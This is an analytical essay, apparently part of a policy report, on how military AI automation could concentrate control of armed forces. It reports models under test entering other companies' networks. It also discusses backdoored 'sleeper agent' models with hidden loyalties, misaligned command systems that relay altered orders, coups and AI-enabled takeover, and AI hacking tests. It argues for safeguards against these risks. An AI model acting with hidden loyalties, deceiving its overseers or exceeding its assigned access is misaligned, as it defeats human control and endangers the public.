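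The survey is good evidence that the temptation exists, but weaker evidence that the threat would work, because respondents could accept that the imaginary system was automatic. A real NATO government would have to wonder whether Russia had secretly kept an off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous, and Petrov's case suggests why. In 1983 he kept a false alarm from going further, and a fully automatic system would have had nobody to do that.

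### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s.

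Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind such reviews: that systems mostly behave as their engineers designed them to, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that adequate testing is possible. A language model that helps write an intelligence assessment puts all three in doubt. She argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person relies on AI-generated assessments or has so little time that only AI can keep up.

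A review would need to trace a warning from the sensor to the president and record every model involved. It might find that two apparently independent warnings had passed through the same model. Governments could then make sure that at least one route to the president avoids that model. Reviewers could also run old false alarms, including the 1979 one caused by a training programme, through the new systems and check the resulting advice.

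This proposal has an advantage over a treaty because a government can begin without waiting for its rivals or revealing anything to them. But China would gain little reassurance from an American review it could not read, unless the two governments at least compared their methods.

The reviewers would also need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and few people do. Williams writes that the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The reviewers would have to work quickly too, because if the intelligence agencies followed Hegseth's target of using new models within 30 days of release, the models behind a president's briefing could change several times before a review was finished.

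## How automation could put an armed force under the control of a few

Stanislav Petrov could stop a false alarm from going further because the Soviet warning system still included a person. An order to turn an army on its own government also depends on people, any of whom can object. If machines replaced most of those people, a president, a hacker or a faulty AI system could direct much of a country's force without persuading anyone.

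### Why a coup needs other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers followed their orders slowly. Lawmakers got inside, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

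In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) notes that soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what their unit sees, delay a reckless one and refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Armies keep this freedom narrow because units that all followed their own judgement would get in each other's way. But it means that a commander's subordinates won't all automatically carry out a bad order.

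The same freedom protects against honest mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recounts how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed war had broken out, and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

Plotters don't need most of the army on their side, but they do need a few people to act and a great many others not to interfere. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a career advice organisation, lists coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey in the 1960s, and by ten in Ghana in 1981. It cites Naunihal Singh's argument that coups are coordination games, in which a small group wins by keeping everyone else from organising against it. Other units may stay in their barracks because they fear bloodshed or think the plotters have already won. The coup in Gabon failed within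 days because French troops put the president back in office.

### From the edge of the force to the middle

Torges expects machines to replace people first at the edge of the command network, where troops apply force. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the crew of one aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. The drones replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused to follow an order.

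The next step is a lead drone, or "mothership", that receives a general objective, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and decides which drone should attack which target. The person who used to coordinate the attack now only sets the objective. Other systems could direct several lead drones in the same way, and further systems could direct those, until one person commands a fully automated force.

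Armies might want such a force because it would be very fast and well coordinated, but it would also be easier to capture. Torges argues that the risk depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, where a node is any person or machine that receives orders and passes them on or carries them out. By default, that number falls every time a machine replaces a person, so the risk grows long before machines have replaced every officer.

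Suppose a general commands four colonels, each colonel four captains, each captain four lieutenants and each lieutenant 30 soldiers, for a total of 2,004 people below the general. To seize the capital, the general needs half the force to comply, which means two colonels, eight captains, 32 lieutenants and 960 soldiers, or 1,002 people in all.

Suppose machines replace the lowest rank, then the next. If each person who has to take part has an independent 1% chance of warning the authorities in time, the chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of participants.

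| Ranks below the general that are still human | People below the general | People who must comply | Chance that nobody gives a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,004 | 1,002 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Colonels, captains and lieutenants | 84 | 42 | 66% |
| Colonels and captains | 20 | 10 | 90% |
| Colonels | 4 | 2 | 98% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the protection against a plot disappears when drones replace the ordinary soldiers, even if the army keeps all its officers. The 1 in 24,000 figure is too optimistic about today's armies, because soldiers watch what the others do, many learn of a plot only when they are already on the move, and a general can pick the most loyal colonels. The ten soldiers in Ghana did not face odds like that. Even so, replacing soldiers with drones still reduces the protection.

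The table also includes only people in the chain of command. If a single company's model ran all 64 drone platoons, the engineers who train that model could influence every platoon without appearing on the army's organisation chart.

### Outside attackers

A foreign hacker who forged an order today would still have to fool the people who received it, and an officer told to shell his own capital would probably call to confirm it. A drone swarm that accepted the forged order as genuine would carry it out. The attacker might also just disable the swarm on the day of an invasion.

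When one firm supplies many forces, a hacker who finds a flaw in its software may be able to reach all of them, including allied armies. The firm also becomes a target, since an intruder there could tamper with the next version before delivery. The US military guarded against this by testing each new version of Claude before accepting it. Cheap drones may be harder to protect this way because their makers have to update them often to keep up with an enemy's jamming, which leaves less time to inspect each update.

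### Insiders and hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could help a few insiders, who already have legitimate access to the armed force, seize a state. Davidson, who is at Forethought, discussed the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. He might not need to ask for personal loyalty explicitly, because a model that obeys every order from the top of the chain of command will also obey an order to arrest the legislature. If a developer met a request like the Pentagon's for "minimal refusal rates" without making an exception for unlawful orders, its model would be roughly this obedient.

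A leader who depends on one AI supplier has to win over only that supplier. If there are several, one may refuse and say so publicly, as Anthropic did over its contractual limits, and that at least warns everyone else.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe hidden loyalties. A developer, or a few of its employees, could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve them when a certain signal appears. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls such models "sleeper agents" and gives the example of one that targets allied forces once its trigger conditions are met.

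Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Better-hidden objectives might be easy to find too. Testers could try a model in a huge range of situations, study its internal workings, or search its training data for the unusual material that planting a secret loyalty might require. But auditors may not get enough access, and a company far ahead of the rest could hide a loyalty from testers with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could also pass on its loyalty if its developer used it to help build the next model. Anthropic's own auditing missed severe misalignment that nobody had tried to hide, so it would be unwise to count on audits to catch a loyalty that a skilled insider had hidden.

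A common supplier matters most when its models have a hidden loyalty. Suppose the army, the national police and the intelligence service all use one company's models. In an ordinary coup attempt, the police might resist the army. But a handful of the company's employees could give all of its models the same hidden loyalty, including those in the systems that might otherwise have resisted. No public evidence shows that anyone has planted such a loyalty in a military model.

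The remaining mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan a takeover, break into computers, design weapons or sway officials. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, so their leaders may have such access before the government does. If a single firm were far ahead, the government would have no comparable system to help it detect or oppose the firm's actions. The Pentagon's current mix of suppliers gives some protection, because several companies have advanced enough AI to check one another's work.

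A plotter also has to trust the machines. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI could deter some people from trying to seize power, since the AI might turn on them. If a plotter went ahead anyway and the AI had aims of its own, the plotter would already have removed the people who could have stopped it.

### Misaligned systems

A misaligned system in the middle of the chain of command could receive genuine orders and pass on different ones. The officer above it would read reports written by that same system, and the drones below would receive instructions from a legitimate superior. Torges also includes ordinary catastrophic mistakes in this category, though they require no hidden aim. For example, a lead drone told to suppress air defences might mistake a civilian airport's radar for part of them and send the swarm there.

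If every layer runs the same company's model, the lower layers may share such a fault and so are less likely to catch it. In 2026, models under test entered other companies' networks, which makes it harder to assume that a model will stay within its assigned task. Disempowering a government would take much more than breaking into a network. It would require sustained planning and control of a large force that does not yet exist.

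### Three safeguards from nuclear practice

States with nuclear weapons have long had to manage overwhelming force in a few hands. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

He calls one of them integrity of command, which means the force acts only on genuine orders. A commander can sign an order with a secret digital key, and each drone can check the signature but cannot produce one. Nuclear forces use codes and electronic locks for similar purposes. Signatures would stop most forged orders, but not a genuine one from a president planning a coup. They would also fail if a misaligned lead drone had its own valid key and used it to sign the orders it passed down.

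Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach, so that a compromise causes a partial disaster instead of a total one. In the example above, the army could divide its 64 platoons into four groups with separate keys and models from different companies. Someone who captured one group would have a quarter of the force, and the other three could resist. Dividing the force costs money and sacrifices some of the coordination that made the swarm attractive. It also works less well if the four companies' models share faults, as tests on language models suggest they might.

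Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. An army could require a second party to agree before it commits its forces, or let people and machines lower in the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Under the two-person rule, no member of a nuclear crew can launch alone. The United States doesn't apply that rule to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

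Torges thinks commanders have good incentives to adopt integrity and containment, because both keep enemies and faulty machines from taking control of their forces. They may have less incentive to adopt soundness of command, which limits the commanders themselves and usually needs their approval. For example, a defence minister will readily pay for encryption that keeps out foreign hackers but may be less eager to buy drones that can refuse his orders.

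Commanders also have legitimate reasons to resist requiring a second signature. It takes time, and an enemy could try to kill or cut off the second signer. The president has sole authority over nuclear weapons partly because a missile attack might leave only minutes to respond. That reason is much weaker for an order to send a drone force into one's own capital, because an hour's delay would rarely be fatal to the country.

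### How far automation has gone

No country has an army like the one in the last row of the table. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives examples of AI systems for real-time targeting or coordination that armed forces had demonstrated or deployed in the air, on land, at sea and in command. These range from drone swarms to planning software, and most are used in only a small part of a much larger human force.

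Automation is advancing fastest where people have trouble intervening. When an enemy jams the radio link, a remotely piloted drone becomes useless, but an autonomous one can keep operating. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is therefore most useful where no human fail-safe is available.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a headquarters for this kind of warfare, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy, such as buying its own equipment. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026).

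The US armed services are reorganising around autonomous warfare, and each will set up a component command, as Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army has ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Scanlon's *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

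The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which in practice means using cheap drones to destroy expensive weapons.

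It is further from Torges's scenario than its name suggests, because "unmanned" includes drones that a person steers from a distance. The Pentagon has not said how many will select their own targets. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which would spread control. But he plans to "fuse procurement with operations", and a single headquarters that both buys the drones and helps direct their use could easily settle on one supplier's software for everything.

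Congress must authorise a combatant command like this, Vincent writes, and the Pentagon intends to discuss the new powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If legislation does not come, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may be routine planning in case Congress is slow, but it would let the Pentagon create much of the command without the vote that normally gives Congress a say in how it works. None of the milestones that Vincent reported concerns safeguards against misuse of the force, though one would not expect to find them in a one-page list of deadlines.

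Suppliers are also helping to shape longer-term plans. In the same September speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its co-directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, whose Grok AI model the Pentagon uses, and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

### Are present forces too human for this to matter?

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and AI has so far given them new tools but replaced few of them. GenAI.mil had reached 1.5 million users when Nichols (2026) wrote *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, and each of them can still notice a strange request. Drones also need people to load, charge and repair them. A general who seized the capital with a drone swarm would soon need mechanics, and then police, tax collectors and a working electricity grid. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature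 democracies.

This is a good reason to think that an automated coup in the United States is unlikely in the next few years, but it applies less to other countries. In some of them, ten or 150 soldiers have been enough to topple a president, and a few hundred autonomous drones might be enough too. A small state that imported its drone force would also depend on a foreign company's software. And because a coup can succeed in a night, it could be over before the mechanics' refusal to work had any effect, which would take days.

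Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. One such weapon would be far from a decisive share of an army. But armies keep equipment for decades, and building in separate keys and a second approval from the start is much cheaper than adding them to thousands of drones later. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 but have not yet agreed on binding ones.

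### Machines that refuse orders

Letting machines refuse unlawful orders would create dangers too. If a missile-defence system paused to check whether an interception was legal, the missile could destroy a city. An enemy could learn what triggers a refusal and fake it, for instance by making a column of tanks look like an aid convoy. And a misaligned model with permission to disobey unlawful orders could use that permission to justify ignoring the people in charge.

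Copies of one AI model are more likely than human officers to all obey or all refuse an unlawful order together. If each of a general's 64 lieutenants independently had a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If 64 copies of a model replaced them and all reacted alike, the chance would be only 5%, though a refusal would leave the general with no force at all. Real lieutenants influence one another and real copies see different situations, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, training a model to refuse sometimes would not restore the check that the officers provided.

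Human soldiers are not a very reliable safeguard. Out of fear, hatred or habit, many have obeyed orders to massacre civilians. A machine that consistently followed the law would be an improvement, and it could not be bribed or threatened with execution. 80,000 Hours recommends research on AI that follows the law. Torges's argument assumes that machines will be perfectly loyal to whoever commands them, but developers can build them differently if their customers allow it.

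The two dangers are easier to balance if the rules depend on the task. A system that shoots down incoming missiles needs almost no ability to refuse orders, because it attacks only missiles and has seconds to act. An order to use force inside the country, or against the legislature, could require approval from two officials who do not answer to each other. Without the second approval, a drone would stay on the ground, so it would not have to judge whether the order was legal. A plotter would then have to persuade another official, or find someone able to change the software on every drone.

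## How a concentrated lead in AI drives rivalry between states

A government can investigate an AI company on its own territory, but foreign governments have fewer options. If an American developer trained a model far better than anything in China, Chinese officials might not find out how good it was, because companies use some models internally without releasing them. The officials might also expect the lead to grow, since the company could use each model to help build the next, and fear that it would become decisive, enough to let the United States defeat or coerce China without heavy losses.

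China could respond by racing, spending more on its own AI and perhaps testing it less. It could sabotage the leader, for example by secretly corrupting a training run. Or it could launch a preventive attack now on a rival it expects to be too strong later. A vague worry is enough for a government to justify a bigger AI budget, but it would have to be very sure of the danger to start a war.

### Breaking into a hardened network

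OpenAI has models that a foreign military has reason to fear. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two of them had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier networks contained a planted weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

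The models started on a machine with network access but no passwords for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research department. The table combines results from AISI and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
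| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. The network was also small and did not use cloud services, unlike the networks of most real organisations.

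The missing safeguards would not reassure a rival government, because a state working with the developer could have them removed. The missing defenders matter more, because a defence ministry watches its networks and 15 hours gives its staff time to notice an intruder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

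These results support the claim that such a model matters strategically, since a government could use it to steal plans or disrupt an opponent's suppliers for a few hundred dollars per attempt. They do not show that it could disable a well-defended military. AISI also tested only OpenAI's models, so the results do not measure OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

### Is the lead growing?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The evaluators spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration.

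The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier work such as planning a military campaign.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the doubling is real, the help researchers get from AI must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and growth in computing power has not changed, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power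 to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of discovery takes about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates around ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American leader and keeps to the old pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap has grown from six months to 18. But the follower may have AI assistants too, and METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so its estimate does not show that the gap between the countries is widening.

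A foreign government also can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment. Chinese officials can read that an American company may have doubled its pace, but they can learn little about how it did so or how long the faster pace might last. They would be prudent to allow for the higher end of the range.

### A model of the race

A government or company that fears falling behind may cut back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, which assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything that matters.

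Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

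If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The gain equals the loss when s = ½. Each team therefore takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster 50% of the time.

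For any number of teams without this knowledge, the same reasoning gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
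| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. But when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes it more likely that a skilled, careful team wins. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

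In this model, lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks. Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. A leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

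The percentages follow from made-up inputs, so they are not forecasts, but the direction of the results weakens part of the case against concentration. In this model, a world with two AI developers is safer than one with five, and a large lead is safer than a narrow one. But the model leaves out the ability of real states to attack a rival that is winning, so a lead big enough to let one country relax might frighten another into using force.

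### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

They argue that a state cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence first. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what they call a "strategic monopoly", for instance by finding every nuclear submarine or building a missile defence that works. Either way, other states have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance.

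Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though they say that keeping it stable would require care.

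The threat works only if a state notices a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Arms inspectors have had better tools for missiles. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts told them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI.

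Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spy on each other's AI projects and allow some transparency into their data centres. This would help because a very large data centre is hard to hide, but it would be less useful for judging what the machines inside are doing. After 11 weeks of cooperation from Anthropic, METR's staff judged that the company's pace of improving its models had probably doubled. They were highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Spies might steal evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, but they would have to interpret it without the company's help.

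Even with perfect information, a state would not know when to act. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should strike (in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps, none of which would look like the moment to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on escalation ladders, so that each side knows which actions will bring which response. A ladder would make threats clearer, but states would still have to agree on which steps in AI research are dangerous.

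Sabotage is also hard to attribute because training runs can fail from ordinary bugs. A saboteur who stays hidden may therefore delay a project without deterring anyone. Claiming responsibility sends a clear warning but invites retaliation. The victim might also blame the wrong country, particularly if several have the skills to carry out the sabotage. As models like GPT-6.2 Astra make hacking easier, the number of possible suspects will grow.

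The proposal also assumes that the victim's response will stay limited. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that the threat of a full attack is therefore not credible. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on milder actions, such as corrupting a training run, and suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

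Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 show that a state can destroy such buildings with conventional weapons. But Iran was already at war, whereas a Chinese attack on American data centres would start a new conflict between nuclear powers. It might also disrupt banks, hospitals and the models that US forces were using. Washington could then mistake an attempt to stop one company's training run for the start of a wider attack on US forces.

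Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither gained by hurrying. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike first, and a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival acts may be able to block the attack. Both sides therefore have a reason to hide their work and speed it up.

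Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to set rules for it. That is reasonable for spying and minor sabotage, which governments already practise in other fields. It is much less persuasive for strikes on data centres, because a government that announces a doctrine of such strikes has to prepare to carry them out, and its rival will see the preparations. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and dispersing their own.

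### Would a state really start a war over AI?

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe. Let W be the cost of a war and D the cost of being dominated by a rival. Let p be the chance that the rival's lead will become decisive if nobody stops it, and q the chance that an attack would stop it. An attack reduces the expected cost of domination by pqD, so a government that weighed only these costs would attack if

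pqD > W

Suppose a rival state thinks domination would be three times as bad as war. If an attack were certain to succeed, it would be worthwhile once the chance of a decisive lead (p) passed one in three. If the attack's chance of success (q) were only 30%, it would never be worthwhile, even if the lead were certain to become decisive. Dispersing data centres therefore makes an attack less likely by lowering q, provided the rival knows about the dispersal. A government that overestimates p could still start a war without good reason.

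The United States had a temporary lead that looked decisive when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who called for a pre-emptive attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. American leaders did not launch one. A country that leads in AI may also be tempted to attack if it expects its advantage to disappear, although the usual worry is that the country behind will attack.

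Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking this way about AI. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the contest as gradual and think that using AI widely across the economy matters as much as having the best model. This is good evidence against an imminent preventive war. But he was writing before METR's estimate, and he accepts that one side might change its mind if it came to expect a sudden breakthrough.

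### A lead held by democracies

Some people in the AI industry think a large American lead would make war less likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this view. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies with the best AI could be strong enough that no autocracy could conquer or sabotage them. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

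The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how this might work. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, because it could no longer win.

This argument has some merit. A country rarely attacks an opponent that is certain to defeat it, whereas two evenly matched states can each persuade themselves that they will win. In the racing model, a secure leader can also take more safety precautions. If the leader were going to be either the United States or the Chinese Communist Party, most people in democracies would readily choose the United States.

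Before the lead is secure, an approaching American victory might provoke China into "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, which Aschenbrenner himself wants to avoid. China would also have to trust a promise that the United States could break at will once it was dominant. Even if a democracy wins, it may not stay democratic, since the same AI could help a president or a company's leaders take power at home.

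### How long an advantage lasts

Both MAIM and the hope for a democratic victory are based on the assumption that a lead in AI can become decisive. Amadori and colleagues describe how AI that can do all the research needed to improve itself would widen a small gap very quickly, after which the leader could develop weapons that its opponents could not resist. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

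AI capabilities spread fast, which is one reason to doubt that a concentrated lead drives rivalry between states. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested how well 18 models could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Cheap software that guided the models through the attack then closed the gap. A country without the best model might therefore match that model on some tasks by using a weaker one well. Rivals can also steal model weights or learn from published research.

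However, AI may change armies too slowly to give any state a sudden advantage. Mazarr expects progress to be uneven, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. Scientists have to test a model's discoveries, and factories have to build its designs. A model might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but a government would still need years to produce thousands of them, and by then its rival might have a similar model or more missiles.

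Either argument could fail if AI progress keeps accelerating. If a leader doubles its pace, a rival that still takes six months to copy a model falls twice as far behind in that time. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successors succeeded in every completed run, so being one generation behind can mean lacking a capability entirely.

A lead in AI could matter soonest in hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured and a government can use it within hours. The leading country might hope to hack and disable an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent caught up. But it could not safely rehearse the attack on the real systems, and a single surviving missile submarine could destroy many of the attacker's cities.

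## More suppliers, binding rules and outside testing as remedies

A government can do little by itself about a rival's lead in AI, but it could buy from more suppliers, write binding rules for its own forces' use of AI, or let outsiders test its systems. These remedies can conflict. For example, more suppliers would protect an army from one company's failure, but they would also give hostile users more places to look for help.

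### More vendors, public computers and open weights

The Pentagon now buys from several companies, so another vendor can take over if one fails or rejects the Pentagon's terms. It also means that a disloyal employee at one company can affect only part of the force. Using several vendors gives less protection against model errors, because models from different vendors often make the same mistakes.

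More vendors also mean more testing. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests. If each vendor releases six versions a year and the army tests each version, it needs 18,000 tests a year with one vendor and 90,000 with five. Security vetting adds to the burden. Anthropic's facility clearance, for example, took 18 months. An army that can't do all this may test each model less thoroughly.

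Governments can also fund public computers on which universities, small companies and independent testers can train or study models. The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and European countries share supercomputers through a programme called EuroHPC. Public computing makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market, but matching a frontier developer's machines would be very expensive. Most of the computers would also contain Nvidia chips made by TSMC, so the most concentrated layers of the supply chain would not change. For military safety, these machines would probably be most useful for testing, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

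Open-weight models reduce dependence the most, because nobody can switch off an army's copy. Nvidia, which the Pentagon cleared for classified work in May, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. However, hostile users can download such models too, and the developer cannot recall a copy or see what its owner does with it.

### The Iranian targeting handbooks

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did when an Iran-linked user tracked US naval positions with Claude's help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the user turned public information into "targeting handbooks", which included a list of US personnel taken from military photo captions and a list of websites that revealed ship movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial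 controls. The same account was designing parts of a surveillance system for the Iranian state that would combine number-plate cameras with phone tracking.

Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar activity and shared its findings with government authorities. If the user had run an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have seen nothing and could not have warned the US Navy.

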